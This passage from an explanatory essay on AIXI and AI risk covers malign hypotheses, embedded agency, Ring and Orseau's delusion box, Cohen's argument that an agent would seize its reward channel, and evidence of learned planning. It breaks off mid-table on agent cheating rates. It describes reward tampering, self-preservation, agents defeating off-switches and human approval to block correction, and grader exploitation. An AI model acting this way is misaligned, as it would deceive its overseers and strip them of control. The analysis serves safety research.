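The system worked well in a small simulation. An imitator took the place of a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, each with fixed odds of wanting a Michelin star, vegetarian options and two other features. The imitator considered about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. A client quit if the recommendations fitted some other set of odds more than 100 times better than the client's own. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked the agent about 487 questions per run. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three in eight steps, so the imitator consulted the agent on roughly 4% of requests.

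The proven limit on questions is far less encouraging. It bounds the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and it grows with the cube of 1/α. Since α must be smaller than w, the limit effectively grows with the fourth power of 1/w. For the travel agent with equal prior weights, it is about 2 × 10^50. The researchers don't know whether a better proof could reduce it much.

Some queries are unavoidable, as Christiano showed in the comments on Cohen's post. In a simplified version of his example, a thousand false hypotheses each have as much weight as the true one, and each departs from it at a different decision. At every disagreement, the dissenting hypothesis might be the true one, so the imitator has to make a thousand queries.

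A single malign hypothesis with a million times the weight of the truth isn't so bad, because one answer refutes it. But adding 20 irrelevant bits to its program gives about a million versions, each with as much weight as the truth, and each could deviate at a different time. Kosoy sketched a simpler method, for people whose choices involve no randomness, that illustrates how many questions the predictor might then have to ask. It assumes that all malign hypotheses together have a weight of at most ε and that the truth has a weight of at least δ. The predictor answers a yes-or-no question only when one answer leads by more than ε or no remaining hypothesis supports the other. Otherwise, it asks the person. Early on, each reply removes about half the remaining weight. Later, each removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, so the predictor asks at most about ε/δ more questions.

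With the 20-bit gap, ε/δ is about a million, and a large project might manage that many questions. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is 2^100 or more, which would mean about 10^30 questions. If models are a trillion bits long, he argued, it wouldn't be surprising for the honest one to need 100 bits more than an effective malign one. Cohen expected the honest one to be shorter, because a malign program has to compute the true answer and also compute when to deviate from it. He also expected many malign hypotheses to deviate at the same valuable moments, so that one reply would refute them all. Christiano doubted this, since the reasoners behind them would avoid deviating at any moment when the imitator was almost certain to ask.

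Asking is safe only if the person has time to answer. Christiano worried that if trillions of machines relied on such imitators, they might all stop to ask at once. Kosoy suggested starting with a single AI project that would work out how to organise the rest.

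## Agents that are part of the world they predict

AIXI has to model a whole world, unlike an imitator, which has to model only one person. If anyone built AIXI, that world would contain it, but AIXI's equation leaves this out. Each hypothesis is a program that receives AIXI's actions and returns observations and rewards, and nothing else passes between the program and AIXI. This assumption is called the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of what the game computes.

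More computing power wouldn't remove the boundary between AIXI and its environment. AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable hypotheses, so none of its hypotheses can contain a working AIXI. AIXItl has a similar limitation because it needs far more steps per cycle than it allows any of the programs it considers.

### The anvil

Bensinger and Yudkowsky illustrate the problem with a robot that runs AIXI on a magically fast computer in its head. Its makers reward it for scientific discoveries, and it does so well that they let it design its own experiments. The robot then drops an anvil on its head to see what will happen.

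The robot's stream of data has never stopped before, and many programs fit the record so far. Suppose that the shortest program in which an anvil blow ends all reward is 20 bits longer than the shortest one in which reward continues. AIXI then gives the first outcome a probability of about one in a million. If AIXI receives 0.5 units of reward per step and has a million steps left, it would lose 500,000 units if destroyed, but its expected loss is only about half a unit. Any experiment with a larger expected gain than that looks worthwhile to AIXI.

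In Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, a defender of AIXI asks what the robot would expect to see after the anvil lands. Bensinger guesses that it would expect to keep seeing the laboratory, perhaps more clearly without the camera lens in the way. The defender replies that a Solomonoff inductor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will readily predict 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger agrees, but says that a robot's observations before a fatal accident don't count down like this. Its earlier runs of zeros all ended, as did its earlier punishments. He compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting burned or cut while making toast and must estimate how likely the next attempt is to end the universe.

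The defender also suggests letting programs halt or print a special symbol for death. Levin's class already includes programs that stop, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the probability these programs leave unassigned matches a real chance of dying. How that probability affects the agent's behavior also depends on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. If stopping counts as a reward of 0 forever, an agent whose rewards run from 0 to 1 will avoid it. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, makes stopping the best possible outcome.

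### What AIXI can learn about damage

Three AIXI specialists commented anonymously on Bensinger's case, one of them in detail. This specialist argued that, for an agent that cares only about reward, getting no more observations is not really different from seeing black forever with the lowest reward. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable rule for when that happens. It may not know that anvils are dangerous until it has dropped one, but the same is true of any learner. To avoid damage, an agent has to know how its rewards depend on its actions, but it doesn't have to understand its own algorithm.

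The specialist's view also gives a reason to doubt the 20-bit gap. The gap is plausible if the programs only extend a record of pixels. But a program that simulates the laboratory and reads off the signal in the camera cable needs no separate rule about death, because the simulated anvil crushes the simulated cable. A program that exempted the robot's own cable from the physics of all other cables would probably be longer than one that didn't. AIXI could therefore learn a good deal by watching anvils fall on other machines, though Bensinger says it can't learn about its own death by watching others die, as people do, because it doesn't regard itself as one mind among many.

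Bensinger's case is stronger for changes to the agent's reasoning. The specialist's example is a modification after which action 1 has the effect that action 2 used to have. That is just another computable environment, so AIXI can learn to cope with it, although it will think it moved its left arm and see the right one move. A technician might instead offer AIXI a small reward for letting him rewire it to seek *low* rewards. The rewired agent would be incomputable too, so the mixture need not contain any program that predicts what it would do. AIXI's equation also has a max at every later step, so AIXI would value the offer as though it would keep choosing the best actions afterwards, and would probably accept. For the same reason, it sees no benefit in an upgrade to its own reasoning.

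The specialist accepts that AIXI can't understand an incomputable change, and correctly adds that computable agents can't either. But rewiring a real machine produces another computable machine, so a real agent could at least have the right hypothesis. Whether it does depends on how much computation its hypotheses may use.

Could its makers train AIXI to be careful? The specialist thought so, at least for a time, because they could punish it near anything dangerous, much as adults teach children. AIXI explores no more than is rational, so the task might even be easier than parenting. Bensinger lists several ways in which such training could fail:

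- AIXI learns what its makers consider deadly, so it has no reason to fear a danger that they wouldn't notice.
- Small punishments that soon end don't rule out a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, and a good Bayesian might jump to find out.
- AIXI can notice that punishment follows a hand moving towards a button, and infer that there will be no punishment once the hand is gone.

The defender's most drastic proposal is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. The dogmatic prior made AIXI obey in a similar way, with a threat so bad that AIXI never tested it. Bensinger objects that a fear this strong would also affect its other decisions, while AIXI would lose a weaker one by experimenting.

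Self-preservation is often the first example given of a step that helps with almost any goal. But whether AIXI would try to preserve itself depends on its prior, the reward scale and its experience, and changing any one of these could reverse the result. This is little reason to think that other designs would not try to preserve themselves. Bensinger expects that an agent that understood it was a physical object would come to fear death with just about any goal.

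### The delusion box

AIXI's reward comes from its environment. Its hypotheses can describe the sensor, the cable and the person who presses the reward button, so AIXI could learn to tamper with them even if it never understood the computer it runs on.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program for the box. The box runs that program on the incoming observation before the agent sees it. The initial program passes every observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four agents built like AIXI but with different aims.

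| What the agent seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum at every step |
| Observations that satisfy a fixed goal | Produces the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal |
| Correct predictions of its own inputs | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge, by ruling out as many hypotheses as possible | Avoids using it consistently, because its own program can't tell it anything new about the world |

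The reward-seeker's rewards run from 0 to 1. P is the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r is the average reward it could earn honestly if the box exists.

1. Using the box is worth at least P per step.
2. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would always pay the maximum.
3. The agent therefore uses the box once P is above 1 / (2 − r).

If the reward for honest work is 0.5, the agent needs to be 67% sure that the box exists before it will tamper. If the reward is 0.9, it needs to be 91% sure. A higher reward for honest work delays the tampering, but as long as that reward, r, is below 1, the agent will tamper once it has enough evidence that the box exists.

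Ring and Orseau then dropped the assumption that the agent is immortal. They placed its code inside the world, which could read and change it, and had an outside oracle run whatever code was there. In a simplified case, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that sets the box to give zero reward. A reward-seeker with a box then gets a reward of 1 at every step while its code is intact, and 0 afterwards. It therefore has the same utility function as an agent that aims only to keep its original code, and the two behave identically.

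So this agent does protect itself, but only because its code is part of its environment and it knows in advance what will happen if it loses that code. The robot with the anvil lacks both of these conditions. The agent can also still see the world, because it needs to falsify only the reward part of each observation. Unlike a human addict, it keeps its capacity to reason and to notice threats. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace all their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

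They present most of this as "statements" with supporting arguments, not as theorems, and conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. They show that such an agent really would seek knowledge about the world, but this doesn't make it safe. Nothing in its goal would stop it from harming people who got in the way of an informative experiment.

Another repair is to define utility over the agent's learned model of the world instead of its inputs. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, regards this as the natural way to avoid such tampering. Someone who currently cares about their health has no reason to choose a future in which they merely feel healthy. He accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but says that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.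 That reply covers gross errors, but it doesn't explain how designers would find "health" in a model that the agent has learned for itself. If they picked out slightly the wrong thing, it could cause the same sort of trouble as a flawed grader.

### Testing where reward comes from

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already found the box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a capable agent would look for one.

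For example, an AI might run a hospital and receive a reward at each step equal to the share of patients who recover. The staff type this figure into a computer, which stores it in a memory cell. Because they have always typed the true figure, the AI's past data fit both the hypothesis that reward depends on how many patients recover and the hypothesis that it depends on the number in the cell. The AI can distinguish the two hypotheses by changing the number in the cell and seeing what reward it gets.

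Cohen defends the argument in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, where he lists its six assumptions. In plainer words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It isn't strongly biased against the hypothesis about the physical signal.
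4. It can test the difference cheaply, whichever hypothesis is true.
5. If we can't think of a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The hospital example shows how the middle assumptions work together. Suppose the AI earns a reward of 0.9 per step by honest work, has a million steps left, and gives the memory cell hypothesis a probability of 1%. If the hypothesis is true, controlling the cell would gain 0.1 per step, or 100,000 in total, so learning the truth is worth about 1,000 on average. By running the test, the AI loses at most the 0.9 it would have earned in that step. The test is therefore worthwhile unless the hypothesis has a probability below about 1 in 110,000, a handicap of about 17 bits.

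Reward does in fact come from the cell, so the test succeeds. The AI then has a reason to prevent anyone from correcting the number. Raising its chance of keeping control from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 900 units of expected reward over the million steps, and people are the most likely source of interference. By the last two assumptions, the AI can find a way to stop them and will win the resulting contest. Cohen concludes that everyone would die. Like Bensinger's argument about plans, this one supports the claim that humans would lose control more directly than the claim that they would be killed.

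Cohen describes how several of the assumptions could fail. An AI that has only ever seen chess boards may be strongly biased towards the hypothesis that reward comes from winning, because a world that is just a chess board takes far fewer bits to describe than a planet with a computer on it that stores the results of chess games. He expects this exception to matter less for AI systems that do economically useful work, since most of them will need a model of the real world. A short horizon also reduces the incentive to run a test. With ten steps left, the hospital AI would gain only about 0.01 from its test, so it would keep treating patients.

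The expected loss from the test also depends on the staff. A 1% chance that they would notice and switch the AI off for good would make the expected loss about 9,000 units, nine times the benefit. Cohen replies that the assumption requires only one test with a low expected loss among all those the AI could think of, and that people are unlikely to rule out every such test. This seems right for an agent with access to the whole world, but it is much less clear for one whose actions and surroundings people have restricted. Cohen's proposal for avoiding the fifth assumption is to restrict the AI in this way, by sealing it and its human operator in a box together until each episode ends.

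### Whether a trained agent wants reward

Turner rejects an earlier step in the argument. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward is a tool for shaping an agent during training, and that the agent need not come to value it. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as those for recognising trash and moving towards it. It doesn't follow that the robot will look for the source of its reward.

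Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must work out what raises the score and then do that, which amounts to optimising reward deliberately. He argues that once the agent found that this strategy works, it would consider it in other settings and find that it works there too. A commenter on his essay answered with the example of a monk who can easily form the hypothesis that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but avoids them because he knows they would change what he cares about.

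The monk satisfies Cohen's first assumption, so the disagreement is about whether an agent will use its hypotheses to get reward, not how well it can form them. Cohen's video games show that a versatile agent must be *able* to pursue a score, but the claim that it will pursue reward everywhere needs support from the way the agent was trained. His objection to the comparison with humans is stronger. People do avoid some easy sources of pleasure, but evolution gave them drives that they didn't learn from reward, such as sexual attraction, which many people remember feeling before they had any sexual experience. Human restraint is therefore weak evidence about an agent that gets all its goals from reward.

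None of this applies to AIXI, whose equation adds up only rewards. In a comment thread on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner agrees that AIXI does maximise reward in theory. He later wrote that he should have limited his 2022 claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without having it predict the results of its actions. A commenter on *When is reward ever the optimization target* quotes this concession and thinks it excludes every highly capable agent from the claim, because such agents will plan with a model. But an agent can use a model to plan for something other than reward, so the concession narrows Turner's claim without making Cohen's true.

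Cohen assigned rough probabilities to each way humanity might survive, including laws against dangerous agents. He added them as if they never overlapped, which raises the estimate, and got at most a 61% chance of survival. The probabilities are his own judgements. For example, he allowed a 40% chance that the second assumption fails for at least two fifths of the relevant agents.

If the six assumptions hold, several familiar safeguards don't protect the reward signal. A person who approves each action can block only plans that look suspicious, and an agent trying to seize control of anything must avoid suspicion anyway. An off-switch fails if the agent, like the coffee-fetching AI, has already launched a second program to carry on without it. More detailed feedback doesn't help, because it also reaches the agent through a physical channel. Cohen is more hopeful about agents that closely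 imitate a human. Cohen and Hutter argue that even very advanced imitation learners would probably not cause extinction, so their concern is with agents that make long-term plans to reach a goal.

### Putting the agent's actions into the mixture

The most direct way to remove the Cartesian boundary is to have the universal prior predict the agent's actions and observations as a single sequence. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter studied this approach under the name joint AIXI and found mixed results.

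Wyeth and Hutter's negative result concerns a very simple environment, an echo in which the agent picks 0 or 1, receives the same number as its reward and observes nothing else. Ordinary AIXI learns this after losing a fixed number of bits, because its mixture contains the echo as a hypothesis and never has to predict the actions. Joint AIXI does have to predict them, and for some incomputable sequence of actions it never becomes reliably confident that the echo will continue, and the total probability it gives to the echoes shrinks to zero.

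The problem comes from the probability that the universal prior leaves unassigned. If we rescale the predictions so that they add up to one, joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions it takes. Nobody knows whether this extends to environments with randomness. The negative result also depends on an adversary choosing the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. These results all concern prediction, and whether joint AIXI would act sensibly remains open.

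A more complete repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. This could create a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to print 1 or 0, then print the opposite, making any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering such queries at random. If it gives each answer half the time, the program prints each bit half the time, and neither answer is false. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, explained that this lets agents with the oracle reason consistently about other agents that have it too.

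An AIXI with such an oracle is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself. One such oracle is limit-computable, which gives reflective AIXI a randomized anytime algorithm. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. They think its main limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself.

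### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents the most ambitious version so far. Its agents' hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself, how it learns and any other agents. An agent updates on both its actions and its observations. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions converge on the truth, even when other agents are learning at the same time. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct a class of hypotheses that covers all computable universes as well as the universes that contain these agents.

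Because the agent predicts itself and others together, its own choice can be evidence about what they will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will always defect, since that earns more whatever the other does. An agent that is 90% sure its copy will make the same choice expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. It would do so whenever it was more than 5/7 (about 71%) sure.

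The universal prior favours this kind of reasoning. Two unrelated agents with programs of a million bits each take about two million bits to describe, but two copies take only about a million, plus a short instruction to use the program twice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a universal prior over universes, an agent's behaviour always carries some information about the rest of the world. They also prove that, if the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, their behaviour converges to a state in which each does nearly the best it can by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs can differ between agents, so the result allows similar agents to cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will. The people in charge would not always want them to cooperate, for instance if they had set one copy to check the other's work.

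This is real progress for the robot with the anvil. A universe that contains the robot's computer as a physical object can also contain the anvil that destroys it, so no separate rule for death is needed. But convergence is guaranteed only in the long run, and dropping the anvil once would destroy the robot. If its prior strongly favours universes in which it survives the blow, it may still drop the anvil. Self-prediction doesn't secure the reward signal either. An agent that seeks reward and knows exactly where its code and memory cell are has better information for protecting both from anyone, including its makers.

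## How far trained AI systems resemble the ideal

Nobody can run AIXI or any of its embedded successors. The AI systems in use are trained neural networks. Training involves no universal prior and no list of plans, so arguments that start from the ideals apply to real systems only if training produces something similar. Researchers have begun to check this by comparing networks with mixtures they can calculate and by looking inside networks as they select a move or a word.

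### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train networks to do Solomonoff induction. They picked programs at random, ran them, and showed a network only the output, one symbol at a time. Over many such sequences, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayesian mixture of all the programs, weighted by how often each is picked, so training to reduce this loss pushes the network towards the mixture's predictions. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to each new sequence only through what it has read of that sequence so far.

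Without limits on the programs, the source would be Solomonoff's random tape. The researchers had to set limits, so they used a minimal language with seven instructions, ran each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and cut off the output at 256 symbols. They trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. One type was the Transformer, which is used in today's language models, and the largest Transformer they trained had only six layers.

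The researchers also trained networks on a simpler source of data, in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of the bits just before it. An efficient algorithm gives the optimal predictions for this source. The largest Transformer's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones, and the largest LSTM, an older type of network that updates an internal memory as it reads, came close. Ordinary training can therefore produce a network whose predictions resemble an average over a large set of hypotheses, and this averaging is the central operation in Solomonoff induction.

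The results on random programs are harder to interpret. Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions, so the researchers compared the networks with a ceiling on the ideal mixture's loss. If a 30-bit program generated a sequence, the mixture loses at most 30 bits on it. Every type of network had a lower average loss than this ceiling, without access to the programs. But the ceiling is loose, because many programs can print the same sequence and each adds to its probability. If a thousand programs of equal length print it, the mixture's loss is about 10 bits below the ceiling. A network's loss can therefore be below the ceiling and still well above the ideal mixture's. Much of the data was also easy to predict. With plain random sampling, only about one program in 5,000 printed anything other than a regular pattern, although a better way of drawing programs raised that share 137-fold.

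Training on random programs helped the Transformers a little with fifteen other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But they did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they had trained on, while LSTMs did better. Solomonoff induction's guarantees, by contrast, cover sequences of any length. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have its universality.

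The limits on the programs have one advantage for safety. A program limited to 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells is too small to simulate a civilisation, so this mixture can't contain Christiano's malign hypotheses. A network could still learn to mispredict for some other reason.

### The bias that networks start with

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a network could fit every sequence it trained on and still predict anything on the next one, even if the sequences came from the universal prior. Good predictions on new sequences therefore require the network to have a suitable bias before training, in addition to the training data.

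Chris Mingard and colleagues measured a bias toward simple functions in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function can be written as a string of 128 answers, one for each possible input, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. The researchers set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. In place of Kolmogorov complexity, they used a measure based on a common compression method, applied to the string of answers.

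The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. This is a strong bias toward simple functions, but the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, with about 2^K functions having a complexity of K bits. If each of them has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to compute some function of complexity 100 as some function of complexity 20. The measurements came close to this balance. If the bias were half as steep, with each function's probability proportional to 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as likely as those of complexity 20.

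The researchers then weakened the bias by drawing the initial parameters from a much wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but most of the functions drawn were now complex because there were so many more of them. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made any errors, and tested them on the other 64. The version with the weaker bias did much worse when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

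This is fairly direct evidence that a bias towards simplicity helps networks generalise, since the architecture and the data were the same in both cases. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports a similar pattern for two standard sets of small images. The networks trained on these images were too large for a full calculation, so the researchers had to use a different measure of complexity. They expected that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases other than simplicity.

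These results bear on Pope's objection to treating training as a random draw. According to the earlier version, gradient descent finds particular functions about as often as random sampling of parameters does in many small networks, so a random draw is a reasonable model of training for those networks. This doesn't support Bensinger's argument about lethal plans, because the experiments measure how compressible a network's answers are, not how many extra bits it takes to make a plan harmless.

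The compression method is also a crude substitute for program length because it works mainly by finding repeated stretches. A very short program can generate a long run of pi's digits, but the digits contain few useful repetitions, so the method would count them as complex. Mingard and colleagues report that other measures give similar results on their small functions, so this is less of a worry there than for a system that writes software.

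### Whether "approximation" means anything

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn a new task from a few examples may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg argues that claims like this are empty, because every computable predictor approximates Solomonoff induction on some universal machine.

His argument uses the freedom to choose the machine. For any predictor, such as one that gives each bit a 50% chance forever and never learns, there is a universal machine that gives this predictor a very short code and every other program a code of more than 1,000 bits. The usual way to approximate Solomonoff induction is to limit the length of the programs. With a limit of 1,000 bits on this machine, the mixture contains only the chosen predictor. Raising the limit brings in all the other programs, so the machine is universal and the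 predictor is an early stage in a series that leads to the ideal.

Sterkenburg applies this to the work of Mingard and colleagues. He finds it interesting that some networks' bias resembles a popular compression method, but sees little use in calling that bias a substitute for *the* universal prior. He thinks researchers should instead work out which kinds of data a network's assumptions suit. He also thinks the advice to build ever closer approximations amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and questions whether all the mathematics was needed to reach that advice.

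He is right about claims that don't specify the machine. But Grau-Moya and colleagues chose their language and limits before training, and a network could easily have failed to get near the mixture they defined. The claim that a network comes within a given number of bits of a particular mixture is therefore testable. It doesn't justify calling the network universal, though, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

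Ebtekar and colleagues defend the comparison with the ideal more broadly. Networks' ability to represent almost any function does not explain why training finds functions that carry over to new data, since histograms have the same ability and are not considered generally intelligent. They cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, a disproportionate share of the parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Narrow networks can encode small circuits, and a circuit with memory that can run repeatedly starts to resemble a program. A Transformer that writes out intermediate steps has some of this ability. A bias towards narrow networks might therefore become a bias towards short programs in larger systems, but Ebtekar and colleagues say that this remains to be seen.

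Troiani and Murfet connect the two kinds of simplicity mathematically through the learning coefficient, an effective count of a model's parameters. The coefficient is half the actual number of parameters in an ordinary statistical model, but it can be much smaller in a neural network, because many different parameter settings do the same thing. For a broad class of Bayesian models, they prove that each time the data double, the universal prior's extra loss, compared with the best parameter setting, grows by at most about as many bits as the coefficient. For a thousand-parameter model with a coefficient of 50, that limit is about 50 bits per doubling, instead of about 500 for an ordinary model of the same size. But the theorem describes an ideal Bayesian learner and gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that gradient descent finds short programs.

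Sterkenburg and Ebtekar's group both hold that a network needs a bias that the data can't supply, but they disagree about whether the universal prior helps to identify it. The prior has already helped somewhat, because algorithmic information theory led Mingard and colleagues to expect the exponential fall they measured.

### Close on average and wrong in rare cases

A network that is very close to the ideal on average may not share the ideal's guarantees. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied a predictor whose expected total log loss, on sequences drawn from an ideal mixture, exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. They compared its errors across many sources with its errors on a single source.

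- Averaged over all sources according to their prior weights, the total squared error exceeds the ideal's by at most about 0.7 × η.
- On a single source with prior weight w, the excess can be roughly as large as η / w.

Their construction shows how a predictor can be close to the ideal on average and still do badly on a particular source. It uses a source whose opening symbols have a probability of one in a million under the mixture. The predictor copies the ideal everywhere except after this opening, where it guesses blindly for N steps. Each blind guess adds at most one bit of loss, but the opening occurs only once in a million sequences, so the average added loss is at most N / 1,000,000 bits. If η, the allowed average gap, is 0.01 bits, N can be 10,000. The predictor then stays within that gap, yet on this source it makes 10,000 blind guesses in a row, at points where the ideal may give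 the correct symbol a probability close to 1.

Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models can have excellent benchmark scores and still fail badly in unusual situations. One remedy is to train more on the rare cases that matter, though developers have to know beforehand which ones those are. If they raise a family of sources from a millionth of the training data to 1%, the bound's approximation term falls from 10,000 to 1, assuming the network is still within 0.01 bits of the new mixture.

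Changing the universal machine can also weaken the guarantee. If a c-bit interpreter can translate between two machines, a network trained on one machine's mixture still has a guarantee on the other's, but the approximation term can grow by a factor of about 4^c, which is about a trillion for a 20-bit interpreter.

The theorem is relevant to learned graders because they are also predictors that developers fit to ordinary cases, and a search for the highest score takes them far from those cases. In Li and Teng's terms, if a new distribution makes no source more than C times as likely as it was in training, the average excess error is at most on the order of log C + C × η. An agent that searches widely might settle on a plan that had a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in the training data, so C would be a trillion and the bound would be useless. The theorem shows that a low average loss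 can't rule out large errors on such rare plans, though it doesn't show that training produces predictors that make them.

### Looking a few moves ahead

AIXI also chooses its actions by working through possible futures. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network can suggest a move in a single pass. They used tactical puzzles with one best line of play, which are hard to solve without thinking about later moves.

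The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it. They then copied part of the internal state, one square at a time, from the altered run into the original and measured how much this lowered the odds of the correct move. Most squares made little difference, but the effect was unusually large for squares that pieces would move to later in the best line. Cutting a single link that passed information between such squares also had an outsized effect. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal state predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in these positions. The network had therefore learned, without being programmed to, to work out something about later moves and use it to choose the present one.

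Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and found evidence that it considers more than one line. How far the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

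The network's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where the network's middle layers favour the right move but its final output is a different one. The study repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It concluded that learned preferences for certain kinds of move override the look-ahead. Nothing can override AIXI's look-ahead in this way, because its equation always selects the action with the highest calculated value.

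Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found something closer to an explicit plan in a network that plays Sokoban. The player in this puzzle game pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal state, which way the player and the boxes would later move across each square. Together these predictions formed a route, which the network extended and corrected over several rounds of internal computation. When they edited the route in the network's internal state, the network followed the edited version. Extra rounds of computation before the first move also improved its plans.

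Bush and colleagues trained a network with a model-free method, and it learned to plan anyway. This matters for the dispute over whether agents seek reward, because Turner had limited his claim to model-free methods. Developers can't assume that an agent doesn't plan merely because its training method doesn't include planning. However, the network's plans are about boxes, so the experiment doesn't show that it plans to get reward.

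Language models can also plan. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, then chose words that led up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green".

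### From a few candidates to every plan

All of this is planning in a reasonable sense of the word, and it counts against the idea that neural networks only react to their immediate situation. But it is still very far from scoring every plan. At Shannon's figure of about 30 legal moves per position, there are about 22 billion seven-move sequences. Leela's network performs a fixed amount of computation in each pass, and the experiments found signs of a few promising lines, while the model writing the couplet had two candidates.

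The argument that a grader must not be fooled by any plan was about agents that search without limit, and no experiment has found such an agent. For real systems, it matters more whether a narrow search can find the grader's mistakes. It might, since even an agent that improves a plan one part at a time can end up with a plan that the grader badly overrates. The risk also depends on which candidates the agent considers. A network trained on human games or writing will mostly generate moves or words that people might have considered, and a grader is more likely to judge those accurately.

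Developers also often add search around a network, so looking only inside the network can underestimate how much the whole system searches. In normal play, Leela examines a great many positions before each move. A language model can write a hundred solutions, from which another program picks the one with the highest score. A software agent can try a change, read the error message and try again until the tests pass.

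Training is itself a search. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a huge number of attempts, and the training method makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If one attempt in a million happens to fool the grader, this will occur about a hundred times in a hundred million attempts, and each success makes the trick a little more common. The finished system may then use the trick without ever having searched for flaws in the grader. A system can therefore exploit its grader even if it has no internal search over plans, so it is worth measuring directly how often current systems do this.

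### How often current agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on their tasks across 25 scenarios. The last column below is calculated from these rates, assuming ten independent tasks drawn at random from the same scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in ten tasks |
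|---|---|---|
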